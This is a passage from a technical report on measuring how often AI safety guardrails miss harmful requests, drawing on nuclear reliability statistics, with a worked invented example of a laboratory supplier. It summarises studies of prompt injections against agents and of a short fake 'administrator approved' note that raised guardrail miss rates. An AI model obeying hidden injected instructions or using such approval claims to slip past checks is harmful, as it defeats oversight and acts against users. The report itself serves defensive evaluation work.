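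An organised campaign can cause the same problem but be harder to spot, since its members may reword a shared method. Zhao recommends recording the order and boundaries of conversations and which ones share a user or an incident, as far as privacy rules allow. Adding a field for known templates takes little work, and an analyst can't easily recover that information after the company has deleted the text.

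### Stopping when the result looks good

A company that checks its results every week will be tempted to stop testing when they look good. Suppose the supplier wants to show that its miss rate is below 5%. It can do so with no misses in 59 demands, at most one in 93, or at most two in 124. If the true miss rate is exactly 5%, the classifier has at most a 5% chance of passing each test on its own.

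If the company instead checks after 59, 93 and 124 demands and stops at the first pass, the classifier gets three chances, and its probability of passing rises to about 9%. Two further checks, at 153 demands allowing three misses and at 181 allowing four, raise it to nearly 12%. If the company were willing to continue indefinitely, the classifier would almost certainly pass eventually. The company would report 95% confidence whichever check the classifier passed, although its procedure no longer provides that confidence.

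Ending a pilot at the first miss distorts the estimate in the opposite direction. If the true miss rate is 2%, the sample proportion at that point averages about 8%, because early misses produce very high figures.

A company that stops testing at the first favourable Jeffreys bound will approve borderline classifiers more often than it intends. Some statisticians would object that a Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on why testing stopped. That is correct if the prior expresses what the company believed beforehand, but a Jeffreys prior rarely does, since analysts choose it for convenience.

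The simplest protection is to fix the number of demands, or the end date, before testing starts, as the supplier did with its six-week pilot. A company that wants to look early can plan a few checks and divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them. With three checks, each must reach 98.3% confidence, and passing at the first one takes 80 demands without a miss instead of 59. Zhao points out that continuous monitoring also needs rules that allow for repeated decisions. A company that recalculates its bound every month and announces the best one has the same problem as one that stops testing when its results happen to look good.

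### What typical volumes can support

With one miss in 60 demands, the supplier can say with 95% confidence that its classifier misses fewer than 10% of first attempts, which is the numerical limit for SIL 1. This assumes the accounts are independent. The supplier can't tell from these records whether the miss rate is nearer 1% or 5%. To claim SIL 2, which requires a miss rate below 1%, it would need another 413 demands without a miss.

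Small samples are better at revealing large increases in the miss rate than slight ones. Suppose an update raises the rate from 2% to 20%, and the company reads every conversation for two weeks, which yields about 20 demands. It has a 79% chance of seeing three or more misses, compared with less than 1% if the rate is still 2%. For a similar chance of detecting an increase from 2% to 4%, the company would need about 450 demands. Collecting them would take most of a year of full review, and the company would probably have changed the classifier again by then.

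More traffic narrows the binomial interval, but sampling error may not be a company's main source of uncertainty. If people had found the larger invented chatbot's 50 misses by reading every conversation, the 95% interval for its miss rate would have been 8% to 14%, instead of the 0.3% to 41% from a random sample of 2,000 conversations. More demands do not correct a biased judge or an unrepresentative set of records, as Zhao also points out. A service with 100,000 demands and no recorded misses could calculate an upper bound of 0.003%, but that figure would be meaningless if the reference judgement overlooked one miss in every 1,000 demands.

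At ten usable demands a week, a company would take too long to collect enough data in its own log to support a claimed miss rate of 0.1%. To estimate the rate more precisely than the log allows, it needs outside evidence, most obviously the records of other guardrails.

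## Choosing records from similar systems

Records from another company's guardrail can help the laboratory supplier only if that guardrail does much the same job under much the same conditions. Nuclear engineers face the same problem whenever a plant installs equipment it has never used before, and they handle it with databases, grouping rules and standards. The rules and standards need some adapting for guardrails, and nobody seems to have built equivalent databases for guardrails yet.

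### How engineers borrow failure data

An engineer who needs a failure probability for a new pump usually starts from a *generic database*, which combines failures and demands from many plants and sorts them by component and failure mode. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) provides one for US nuclear power plants, covering components such as valves, pumps, generators and circuit breakers. It is the third update of the collection and relies mostly on data from 2006 to 2020, while the original relied mostly on data from 1998 to 2002. For failures on demand, it gives a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each probability between 0 and 1 is. The NRC uses these distributions in its risk models of individual plants, and an analyst with a few local records can use one as a prior.

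Atwood and colleagues group components by design, frequency of operation, environment, operating mode and medium (the substance flowing through the component). A pump that moves silty river water wears differently from one that moves clean water, so an average failure rate over both may be inaccurate for either. Ma and colleagues separate pumps driven by electric motors, steam turbines and engines, and treat motor-driven pumps on standby separately from those that run regularly.

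An entry for the right component can still mislead. Before using one, an analyst needs to check six things:

1. Do the component boundary and failure mode match those in the analyst's own risk model?
2. Do the numbers come from counted failures or from expert opinion?
3. Are the records recent enough to describe the equipment in question?
4. Does the database already include the analyst's own plant, whose failures would then count twice?
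5. Did two databases that seem to agree take their numbers from the same older source?
6. Is the published figure a mean, a median or a deliberately cautious value?

All six apply to guardrails. The fifth is easy to overlook because researchers often test guardrails on the same public prompts. Five evaluations of one guardrail on the same 2,000 prompts cover only 2,000 different demands.

### "Proven in use" and "prior use"

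IEC 61508 sets stricter conditions for relying on a component's history in a safety system. A component is *proven in use* if operating experience shows that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the integrity level it has to support. It must have a clearly restricted and specified function, and the experience must come from a specific configuration of it. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. If they differ, the engineer has to analyse the differences and test whether they matter.

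The 2000 edition of the standard also told engineers to count earlier operation only if people had effectively detected and reported all failures during it, a condition few guardrail logs would meet.

IEC 61511 has a related route called *prior use*. It asks for four kinds of evidence:

- the manufacturer's systems for managing quality and configurations
- adequate identification and specification of the device
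- the device's performance in similar operating environments
- the volume of operating experience

If the vendor of a hosted guardrail changes the model without announcing it, customers cannot tell which of their records belong to the version they are using now. This alone can make the records unsuitable for estimating the current version's failure rate.

Both routes concern the history of one product. A company that had run an unchanged classifier on similar traffic for two years might be able to argue by analogy that it was proven in use, but the supplier cannot make that argument from the records of somebody else's classifier, which are only partial evidence about its own. The standards were also written for sensors, valves and conventional programs, so a guardrail that matched their criteria well would still not be compliant.

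### Translating the criteria

The table gives a guardrail counterpart for each of the five grouping criteria. "Measured" means at least one published test has found a difference in guardrail performance. "Analogy" means the criterion is plausible but is based on reasoning from other equipment.

| Criterion | Counterpart for a guardrail | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Type of guardrail, training data, prompt, threshold | Measured |
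| Medium | Text, images, audio or an agent's actions | Measured, except for audio |
| Environment | Policy categories, language, attack pressure, users | Measured, except for users |
| Operating mode | Conversation length, point at which it acts, how much context it sees | Measured for context only |
| Frequency of operation | Demands per day | Weak analogy |

How often a pump runs matters because its parts can seize while it is idle. A classifier's weights don't change between demands, so a guardrail that receives three harmful conversations a day is in no worse condition than one that receives 300. Frequency could still matter for outages, which may go unnoticed for longer when demands are rare.

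Which design similarities matter depends on the type of guardrail. A rule that blocks listed words will behave identically in any chatbot, so its record carries over as long as users phrase their requests in similar ways. A linear probe's record depends on the main model whose activations it reads, as Shire and Kim's results showed. A fine-tuned classifier's record depends more on its training data than on the chatbot it protects.

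For a prompted model, the prompt is part of the design. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested each of three models with three differently worded prompts for rating the risk of actions taken by an AI agent (a language model that uses tools, for example to send an email or move money). On a set of 60 labelled actions, the AUROC of two of the models stayed roughly the same across the prompts. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUROC of 0.96 with two of the prompts and 0.83 with the other. Companies that use the same model with different prompts therefore can't assume that their guardrails are alike.

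Size is a poor substitute for design when judging whether two systems are similar. Ray had 23 models rate the same 132 instructions and found that the number of parameters did not predict how well a model separated harmful instructions from harmless ones. On another benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.58, while Qwen2.5-3B, less than half its size, reached 0.86. These test sets are too small to show that any two of the models are equally good.

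Models with similar AUROCs can also have different miss rates. Three of the models had AUROCs of about 0.81 on the 132 instructions, but they missed different shares of the harmful ones at the low false-block rates that companies usually want. A borrowed record should therefore include its threshold and false-block rate.

### How badly transfer can fail

The best evidence on transfer comes from two 2026 studies of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guardrail classifier Meta released in 2024 to detect harmful content such as violence or hate. Both studies tested it on material unlike the English chat messages it mainly handles.

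Ray used it to check an agent's actions, testing it on the set of 60 labelled actions compiled for the paper and on cases from AgentDojo, a public test environment in which agents handle email, banking and travel. AgentDojo's harmful cases are *injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent will read. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested the classifier on prompts in the Chinese used in Taiwan.

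| Test | Harmful cases | Missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled agent actions | some of 60 | 15% | 9% |
| AgentDojo injections | 35 | 46% | 10% |
| Taiwanese prompts | 133 | 44% | 2.6% |

Applying the 15% miss rate to AgentDojo would have predicted about 5 misses in 35 demands, but there were 16. The false-block rate was nearly the same in both tests, so it did not reveal the problem. Ray attributes the gap to the classifier's categories of harmful content, which only partly cover what an agent must not do. For example, an instruction to send a file to a stranger contains nothing violent or hateful, and it is harmful only because the user never asked for it.

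The AgentDojo figure is rough. A count of 16 misses out of 35 gives a 95% interval of about 29% to 63%, and the classifier was given each injection as a bare instruction, without the emails or web pages around it. A guardrail with more context might do better, depending on the model. In another of Ray's experiments, models rated the risk of the actions in 123 pairs. The two actions in each pair were identical, but one was instructed by the user and the other by a tool's output, which made it unauthorised. Qwen2.5-7B gave the unauthorised action a higher risk score in 116 pairs, but Qwen2.5-3B gave both actions the same score in 108.

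The Taiwanese study shows more clearly why the classifier failed. Chu and colleagues found that about 69% of the 58 missed prompts were mock questions, a style common on Taiwanese internet forums. Taiwanese readers recognise these prompts as hostile, although their literal wording expresses only idle curiosity. The classifier also missed sexual slang from Taiwanese Hokkien written in Chinese characters chosen for their sound.

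Training a guardrail on a language doesn't solve this problem. Chu and colleagues point out that a word for "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan often means "wife" elsewhere in the Mandarin-speaking world, and that people in Taiwan and Singapore may disagree about whether a prompt on same-sex marriage is harmful. They also tested Qwen3Guard, whose developers had trained it on roughly 107,000 Mandarin prompts. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 of the 532 harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral speech by Taiwan's president on the war in Ukraine.

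A shared base model is not enough to make two guardrails a match either, because fine-tuning can greatly change the miss rate. When Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-Guard-3-8B on about 16,000 prompts from their own collection, its miss rate on the Taiwanese test fell from 44% to 6%, and it flagged only 0.2% of harmless prompts. The improvement is probably smaller in real use, because the training and test prompts came from the same collection.

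Only 48 of the 1,302 harmful prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot. Another 621 were forum posts, and a language model wrote the remaining 633, so the 44% miss rate isn't an estimate for a live Taiwanese chatbot. The harmless prompts came from texts that automated tools had scored as low in toxicity, so they were probably easier than average to recognise as harmless. The study also had no matching English test, so it can't show how much of the miss rate is due to language alone.

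A short attack can also raise the miss rate sharply. Ray added a 16-token note to harmful instructions, claiming that an administrator had already approved them. With the note, the miss rate was clearly higher for 8 of 11 models, by 20 to 60 percentage points. It fell for two Claude models, but the drop could be due to chance.

### From a fixed benchmark to live use

A guardrail's results can also change when it moves from a fixed set of prompts to a running agent, even if the subject and the attacks stay the same. On the 132 AgentDojo instructions, Gemma-2-9B separated harmful instructions from harmless ones fairly well (AUROC 0.81). Ray then used it as a guardrail for a live agent on two groups of AgentDojo tasks, at three thresholds. None of the thresholds significantly reduced the number of successful attacks. On the banking tasks, the strictest threshold blocked 35% of the agent's actions,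 but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 in 144 runs, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 41% to 33%.

Part of the reason is that a block changes what the agent does next. In 389 pairs of runs, one with a guardrail based on Qwen2.5-3B and one without, 34 attacks succeeded only without the guardrail and 5 succeeded only with it. In those 5, blocking one action led the agent to a different attack. With a less strict guardrail based on Qwen2.5-7B, the counts were 29 and 22, a difference that chance could explain.

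In a live service, unlike a fixed benchmark, the guardrail's decisions can change which requests it receives later. This problem is probably smaller for the supplier's chatbot, because a conversation ends when it is blocked. But a blocked user can still open a new conversation and reword the request, which is one reason the supplier separates first attempts from repeats.

All of these tests used fairly small, openly available models, and most are about two years old. Newer guardrails may transfer better, but the existing evidence doesn't show how much. A company should therefore assume that if the domain or language differs, a borrowed miss rate could be wrong by a factor of three or more, as the miss rate differed between Ray's two tests.

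### What there is to borrow

Published evaluations are the easiest records to obtain, and the better ones report both misses and demands. An analyst can take 58 misses in 133 harmful prompts from the Taiwanese study. Ray has also published the individual scores from the experiments, so an analyst can work out the misses at a different threshold. Evaluations usually lack an operational profile. If the prompts have been public for a while, a guardrail's developers may also have trained on them, which would make its miss rate look too low.

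*System cards*, the reports that developers publish with new models, often describe how a complete service responds to harmful requests. Those results combine the guardrail's blocks with the main model's own refusals. System cards also often give a percentage without the number of requests, so an analyst can't tell whether "99% blocked" is based on 100 requests or 100,000. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 4.7% for one miss in 100 requests, but just over 1% for 1,000 misses in 100,000.

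Incident databases record failures but not the demands that systems handled correctly. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, note that the AI Incident Database collects its cases mainly from news reports. Fifty reported failures could come from 500 demands or 50 million, so the reports alone are not enough to estimate a miss rate.

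Zheng and colleagues set up DR-AIR, a public repository of reliability data for AI systems, because existing datasets were scattered across disciplines that use different terms. They say such data are scarce because developers tend to put accuracy and speed ahead of reliability, universities lack the facilities to test systems as companies do, and companies treat their own failure data as confidential. Their example studies mostly concern self-driving cars and image classifiers, and none covers a guardrail on a language model.

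Companies that test self-driving cars in California report *disengagements*, occasions when the car hands control back to the driver, and the published data also cover mileage. These records are more useful than a list of crashes from the news because researchers can use them to calculate a rate per mile. But studies can define failure differently. Zheng and colleagues describe one study that counted disengagements and another that counted errors in the car's perception of its surroundings, so it would not make sense to add the two counts together.

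No handbook appears to exist that gives miss rates for guardrails by type and conditions of use. A useful entry in such a handbook would need to state:

- the guardrail's version, component boundary and threshold
- the policy it enforces and the languages it handles
- the source of the demands and the way people found the misses
- the numbers of misses and demands, and the false-block rate

Zheng and colleagues recommend recording conditions like these as *covariates*, variables that a statistical model can use to explain differences in failure rates. An analyst with hundreds of misses could estimate how much a change of language raises the miss rate and adjust a borrowed record accordingly, but with only ten or twenty misses spread over several guardrails, the adjustment would be mostly guesswork.

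Until such a handbook exists, a company's best source is probably another company with a similar product. A competitor may not want to reveal its failures, but it could provide the two counts and a description of the conditions without sharing any conversations. An industry association could collect these figures and remove the companies' names.

### Five candidates for the laboratory supplier

The rest of the example is invented, like the supplier itself. The supplier asks five companies for records. Before it sees any counts, its analyst writes down four conditions that a record must meet:

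1. The guardrail's main job is to stop people getting help with dangerous substances.
2. It reads typed conversations with a chatbot.
3. The demands come from ordinary users, with only the first harmful conversation from each account.
4. People read every conversation, or a random sample large enough to estimate the misses, and the number of demands is known.

The analyst will accept differences in guardrail type, users and language, but will record them so the calculation can allow for them.

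| Candidate | Guardrail and users | Misses / demands | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: school science shop | Fine-tuned classifier; teachers and pupils; English | 12 / 400 | Keep; users are younger |
| B: garden retailer | Prompted model; home gardeners; English and Spanish | 30 / 500 | Keep; different type, second language |
| C: pharmacy chain | Fine-tuned classifier; patients; English | 4 / 200 | Keep; more questions about medicines |
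| D: warehouse operator | Fine-tuned classifier that checks an agent's chemical orders | 9 / 300 | Reject; the demands are actions |
| E: sister company | Exact copy of the supplier's classifier; laboratory staff; English | 6 / unknown | Reject; no demand count |

Candidate D's miss rate of 3% is close to the supplier's own, but the analyst excludes it because it measures how well a classifier recognises suspicious orders. The two results for Llama-Guard-3-8B show that performance on one kind of demand can be a poor guide to performance on another. Including D's 300 demands would make the supplier's estimate look more precise without adding much relevant evidence.

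Rejecting E is more frustrating, because it is the closest match in the table, with similar users and the same weights and threshold as the supplier's own classifier. The sister company learned of its six misses from complaints. They would suggest a miss rate of at least 3% if it had 200 harmful conversations, and at least 0.3% if it had 2,000. The company could make its record usable by reviewing the conversations the classifier blocked and a random sample of those it passed. The supplier might do well to offer to pay for the review.

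The three remaining records, A, B and C, have miss rates of 3%, 6% and 2%. B has the highest rate, and it also comes from a different type of guardrail and includes a second language. The analyst had decided to accept those two differences before seeing the miss rate, so dropping B now would bias the estimate in the same way as excluding a miss because someone has found something unusual about it. It would be better to ask B, the garden retailer, for separate counts by language. If most of its misses were in Spanish, the supplier could use only the English conversations, provided that it also asked A and C about any other languages in their records.

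*Appendix B Generic Failure Data*, part of a textbook on reliability and risk analysis, also repeats Ma and colleagues' advice that anyone who uses their distributions as priors should check that the prior is consistent with the plant's own data. The supplier has one miss in 60 demands. The chance of seeing one miss or none would be 66% if its true miss rate were 2%, 46% if it were 3%, and 12% if it were 6%, so the supplier's record does not contradict any of these rates.

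This check can only catch large differences. At a miss rate of 10%, the chance of one miss or none in 60 demands is 1.4%, so the supplier would have good reason to question a record with a rate that high. The check would not flag the warehouse operator's record, because its 3% miss rate agrees well with the supplier's own count, even though the operator's guardrail does a different job.

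## Combining borrowed records with the guardrail's own

In our invented example, the laboratory supplier has kept the records of three other companies: the school science shop (12 misses in 400 demands), the garden retailer (30 in 500) and the pharmacy chain (4 in 200). Its own log has one miss in 60. The analyst matched the guardrails on their job and conditions of use, but their miss rates still range from 2% to 6%. The supplier has to decide how much weight to give the 1,100 borrowed demands relative to its own 60. In a Bayesian analysis, the borrowed records enter through the prior, so the analyst has to state their weight openly.

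### Updating a prior step by step

The usual prior for a miss rate q is a *beta distribution*, written Beta(α, β). Its density is proportional to q^(α−1) × (1 − q)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). The parameters α and β act like counts of misses and successful blocks from an imaginary earlier log, so the prior carries roughly as much weight as α + β observed demands.

Suppose the supplier had no borrowed records, only a general belief that classifiers like its own miss between 1% and 10% of demands. Beta(2, 48) expresses this fairly well. Its mean is 4%, it is worth 50 demands, and 90% of its probability lies between 0.7% and 9.3%. The update with one miss in 60 demands then takes three steps:

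1. The prior density is proportional to q × (1 − q)⁴⁷.
2. The probability of one miss and 59 blocks is proportional to q × (1 − q)⁵⁹.
3. Multiplying the two gives q² × (1 − q)¹⁰⁶, which is the density of Beta(3, 107).

In general, after x misses in n demands, Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + x, β + n − x). The supplier's new estimate is 3/110, or 2.7%, with a 90% interval of 0.8% to 5.7%. The upper end of a 90% interval is also the 95% upper bound, because 5% of the probability lies above it.

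The estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample proportion:

estimate = w × (prior mean) + (1 − w) × (x/n), where w = (α + β)/(α + β + n)

Here w is 50/110, so the prior gets 45% of the weight in the estimate. If the supplier had 600 demands of its own, that weight would fall to 8%.

### Whether the three records can count as one

The simplest way to build a prior from the borrowed records is to add them up, which gives 46 misses in 1,100 demands, or 4.2%. This is *pooling*, and it assumes that all three guardrails have the same miss rate. A chi-square test checks whether the records are compatible with that assumption. It compares each company's misses with the number expected at the common rate:

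| Company | Misses | Expected at 4.2% | Contribution to chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science shop | 12 | 16.7 | 1.4 |
| Garden retailer | 30 | 20.9 | 4.1 |
| Pharmacy chain | 4 | 8.4 | 2.4 |

Each contribution is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by the expected count times (1 − 0.042). The total is about 7.9. With three companies, the test has two degrees of freedom. Three guardrails with identical miss rates would produce a total at least that large only about 2% of the time, so the supplier should not treat them as one system.

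More than half the total comes from the garden retailer, and without it the other two pass easily (chi-square 0.5, p about 0.5). But dropping the retailer now would be an exclusion chosen for its result. If the supplier did so and pooled everything that remained, its estimate would be 2.6% instead of 4.1%.

Passing the test would have been only weak evidence that the guardrails had similar miss rates. If each company had supplied half as many records with the same miss rates, chi-square would have been 3.9 and p about 0.14. Many analysts would then have pooled the records, although the guardrails would have differed just as much. The test is least likely to detect a difference when records are sparse, which is also when analysts most want to borrow them. Clustered demands cause the opposite error, because one persistent user can make two identical guardrails look different.

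### Choosing a discount

An analyst can count each borrowed demand as a fraction of a demand, which is a compromise between ignoring the borrowed records and counting them in full. Statisticians call this a *power prior* because it raises the probability of the borrowed records to a power δ between 0 and 1. With beta distributions, this multiplies the borrowed misses and blocks by δ. At δ = 0.1, the 46 misses in 1,100 demands become 4.6 in 110.

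The table starts from the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), and adds the borrowed records at three different weights before the supplier's own.

| Borrowed records | Posterior | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored (δ = 0) | Beta(1.5, 59.5) | 2.5% | 0.3% to 6.3% |
| Discounted to a tenth (δ = 0.1) | Beta(6.1, 164.9) | 3.6% | 1.6% to 6.2% |
| Fully pooled (δ = 1) | Beta(47.5, 1,113.5) | 4.1% | 3.2% to 5.1% |

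Full pooling gives by far the narrowest interval, 3.2% to 5.1%, but that precision is misleading. The interval excludes the observed rates of all three companies that provided the records (3%, 6% and 2%) and the supplier's own 1.7%. It describes an average guardrail that none of the four companies runs. The supplier's pilot also barely affects the estimate, which would have been 4.0% if the classifier had missed nothing and 4.5% if it had missed six.

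Adding the borrowed records at a tenth of their full weight raises the estimate by about a percentage point but barely changes the upper bound. They mainly raise the lower end of the interval, since they make a miss rate well below 1% hard to believe. If the supplier only needs an upper bound, it gains almost nothing from borrowing at this weight.

At δ = 0.1, the borrowed records still count as 110 demands, against the supplier's 60, so the discount is less severe than it sounds. Raising δ from 0 to 0.1 changes the estimate by about two-thirds as much as pooling the records in full. The two sources would have equal weight at δ = 0.055. Analysts should therefore convert a discount into a number of demands before they agree on it.

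The supplier's log cannot determine δ, because one miss in 60 demands is compatible with all three rows of the table. The analyst chooses δ based on how similar the guardrails are, and can set a separate discount for each company. The garden retailer differs from the supplier in both guardrail type and language, so the analyst might count its records at a twentieth and the others at a tenth. That would lower the estimate from 3.6% to 3.2%. As with screening rules, the analyst should write down the discounts before seeing the misses.

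A power prior also suits records from an older version of the same guardrail. The supplier excluded 40 demands, one of them a miss, because an earlier version of its classifier had handled them. Counting them at half weight, without the other companies' records, keeps the estimate at 2.5% and lowers the upper bound from 6.3% to 5.8%. Half is a generous weight, because Shire and Kim measured large changes when the main model that a probe reads was updated. To justify it, the supplier would need evidence that retraining changed its own classifier less.

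### Giving each guardrail its own rate

A *hierarchical model* replaces the chosen discount with an estimate of how much guardrails differ. It gives each guardrail a miss rate of its own and assumes that these rates come from a common distribution. Here that is a beta distribution with mean μ and strength ν:

- each guardrail's miss rate is a draw from Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν)
- each guardrail's misses follow the binomial distribution at its own rate

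The variance of the guardrails' miss rates is μ(1 − μ)/(ν + 1). When ν is large, the rates are nearly the same, so one company's records help a lot in estimating another's rate. Borrowing adds little when ν is small, because the rates are widely scattered.

*Empirical Bayes* methods estimate μ and ν from the borrowed records and then use the resulting distribution as a prior. The supplier's own record stays out of this step because it enters in the update, and counting it in both places would make the result look too certain. A simple version matches the mean and variance:

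1. The average of the three observed rates is 3.67%, which becomes μ.
2. Their variance is 4.33, in squared percentage points.
3. Even guardrails with identical rates would show some variance, because each count is a sample. For these sample sizes that accounts for about 1.12 on average.
4. The remaining 3.21 is the estimated variance between guardrails. Its square root gives a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points.
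5. Solving μ(1 − μ)/(ν + 1) for this variance gives ν of about 109.

The prior is then about Beta(4, 105). Adding the supplier's one miss and 59 blocks gives Beta(5, 164), so its estimated miss rate is 3.0%, with a 90% interval of 1.2% to 5.4%.

The same prior moves the other three companies' estimates much less. The garden retailer's goes from 6% to 5.6%, the pharmacy chain's from 2% to 2.6%, and the science shop's from 3% to 3.1%. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. Each estimate moves towards the common mean, and an estimate based on few demands moves further than one based on many.

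The fitted prior happens to be equivalent to about as many demands as the records discounted to a tenth, yet discounting gave an estimate of 3.6%. About half the gap between the two estimates comes from the half-miss that the Jeffreys prior adds. The rest arises because the power prior weights each demand equally, which gives the garden retailer more influence because it has 500 demands, whereas this fit weights each company equally. If the supplier's classifier is one more draw from a population of guardrails, a company's influence on the average should not grow in proportion to its traffic.

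### What three systems reveal about the spread

The least certain part of this fit is the standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, because it is estimated from only three guardrails. Before removing sampling variation, the observed standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points. If the three values come from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed one to more than six times it, or from 1.1 to 13 percentage points. With 20 guardrails, the interval would run from about three-quarters of the observed standard deviation to one and a half times it.

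More demands from the same three companies would not fix this. They would make the estimates of the three rates more precise, but there would still be only three rates.

The next table shows three spreads, with μ kept at 3.67%. The second column shows how probable the three companies' records are under each spread, compared with the middle row.

| Standard deviation between guardrails | Relative probability of the borrowed records | Prior worth (demands) | Supplier's estimate | 90% interval |
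|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 points | 0.33 | 30 | 2.3% | 0.4% to 5.4% |
| 1.8 points | 1.00 | 109 | 3.0% | 1.2% to 5.4% |
| 0.8 points | 0.91 | 500 | 3.5% | 2.3% to 4.8% |

The records are about equally probable under priors worth 109 and 500 demands, and still a third as probable under one worth 30. Empirical Bayes ignores this uncertainty and treats the middle row as known to be right.

A full hierarchical model instead puts a prior on ν too and averages over its possible values. With so few systems, that prior largely determines the answer. Suppose two analysts consider only the three spreads in the table. The first thinks guardrails usually differ a lot and gives the widest spread a probability of 80%, the middle one 15% and the narrowest 5%. The second reverses these figures. Using all four companies' records, the first estimates the supplier's miss rate at 2.7%, with an upper bound of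 5.3%, and the second estimates it at 3.4%, with an upper bound of 4.9%.

If the target is an upper bound below 5%, the classifier passes under the second analyst's calculation and fails under the first's. The second analyst has a higher estimate but a lower upper bound, because assuming that guardrails are alike gives the borrowed records more weight. Both calculations hold the mean fixed. A complete model would let it vary, which would increase the uncertainty in both results.

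An analyst who uses a hierarchical model for so few systems should therefore report the prior on the spread alongside the estimate, and show at least one reasonable alternative. The model is still better than full pooling, which assumes with certainty that the spread is zero. But the judgement involved in choosing a discount is now made in the prior on ν, where readers are less likely to notice it.

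### Industry averages in nuclear practice

Nuclear analysts seldom fit such a prior themselves, because they can start from the industry-average beta distributions that Ma and colleagues publish, or from gamma distributions for failures per hour. The handbook by Atwood and colleagues shows how to update a prior with a plant's own data, using the same arithmetic as above.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the industry distribution for a pump's failure to start is Beta(1, 999), which has a mean of 0.1%. A plant that records one failure in 100 demands updates this to Beta(2, 1,098), with a mean of 0.18%. The combined estimate is nearly double the industry mean, whereas an estimate from the plant's record alone would be 1%, ten times the industry mean.

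Ma and colleagues also separate the probability that a component fails from the probability that it is out of service for testing or maintenance. A guardrail database would need to do the same. Outages depend on how a company runs its servers, so another company's outage record could be a poor guide even if its classifier matches very well.

The latest update of the collection dropped most data from before 2006, but it used longer periods of data for many of the events that can start an accident because they are so rare. Guardrails change much faster than pumps, so an industry distribution for guardrails might have to exclude records more than a year or two old. The rarest kinds of harmful request would again be the hardest to cover.

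### When the prior and the data disagree

Any informative prior can be wrong about a particular guardrail, so the supplier can check whether its record fits what the prior predicts. Under Beta(4, 105), 60 demands should produce 2.2 misses on average, and the chance of one miss or none is 41%, so the supplier's record is consistent with the prior. The chance of seven or more misses is only 2.5%, so a count that high would have given the supplier good reason to look for a difference it had overlooked, such as an unfamiliar kind of request. This check accepts a wider range of miss counts than a comparison with one fixed rate would, because the prior allows for real differences between guardrails.

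With only 60 demands, the check can show that the supplier's classifier is much worse than the borrowed ones, but not that it is much better. Under this prior, there was a 17% chance of seeing no misses in 60 demands. The supplier would need about 120 demands without a miss for that chance to fall below 5%.

A *robust mixture prior* allows for conflict between the borrowed records and the guardrail's own. Before looking at the guardrail's log, the analyst might give 80% of the weight to Beta(4, 105) and 20% to a uniform prior, in case the borrowed records are irrelevant. The analyst then updates each prior in the usual way, multiplies its weight by the probability of the observed count under the original prior, and rescales the two weights to add up to 100%.

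The borrowed part gives one miss in 60 a probability of 24.5%, and the uniform part gives it 1.6%, so the uniform part's weight falls from 20% to 2%. The table also shows two less favourable results.

| Misses in 60 demands | Sample proportion | Estimate with Beta(4, 105) alone | Final weight of uniform part | Estimate with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 10% | 5.9% | 13% | 6.6% |
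| 12 | 20% | 9.5% | 95% | 20.4% |

With 12 misses, the ordinary prior would have halved the estimate of an alarming miss rate, whereas the mixture gives the borrowed records almost no weight. Six misses are a middle case, where the estimate still depends on the initial weights. Equal weights would have given 7.9% instead of 6.6%.

The mixture has almost no downside for the supplier when the records agree, so it is a sensible default for borrowed data. But it protects only against conflicts that appear in the log. If reviewers overlook the same misses at every company, the prior and the data will agree, and both will understate the failure rate.

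### HIP-LLM

Partial pooling can also work within one system, across the different kinds of task it handles. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model of this type called HIP-LLM. Zhao, a co-author, says the paper gives the first formal definition of reliability for language models that is grounded in software reliability. It defines reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without failure, when those tasks are drawn independently from a given operational profile.

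HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. It estimates success rates, which are the complement of failure rates, in four stages:

1. Each subdomain has its own success rate, and its test results follow a binomial distribution.
2. Subdomains in the same domain share a beta distribution with mean μ and strength ν, as in the hierarchical model above. Results in one subdomain therefore affect the estimate for another.
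3. Domains are independent, so failures in coding do not change the estimate for reasoning.
4. The operational profile supplies weights for combining the subdomains into domains and the domains into an overall rate.

The priors on μ and ν are *imprecise*, meaning that the assessor gives a range for each of their parameters instead of a single value. The software repeats the calculation for many combinations of values from those ranges, 160 per domain in most of the experiments, and reports the lowest and highest results as an envelope. The width of the envelope shows how much the answer depends on the choice of prior.

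The definition's emphasis on future tasks affects the arithmetic. The chance of no misses in the next 100 harmful conversations is about 9% under the supplier's posterior of Beta(5, 164). Treating the 3.0% estimate as exact would give about 5%. The first figure is higher because the true miss rate might be well below 3%, which would make a long run without misses much more likely.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried HIP-LLM on four public tests. The two in the reasoning domain were BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, a set of school reading-comprehension questions. By the paper's table of scores, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 90.9% right on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90.0% and 84.0%. The paper plots the envelopes for three task mixes. Weighting the raw scores by the same mixes gives these failure rates:

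| Share of tasks resembling RACE-H | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 11% |
| 52% | 28% | 13% |
| 90% | 41% | 15% |

GPT-4o's failure rate more than triples between the first and last rows, while Sonnet 4.5's changes little.

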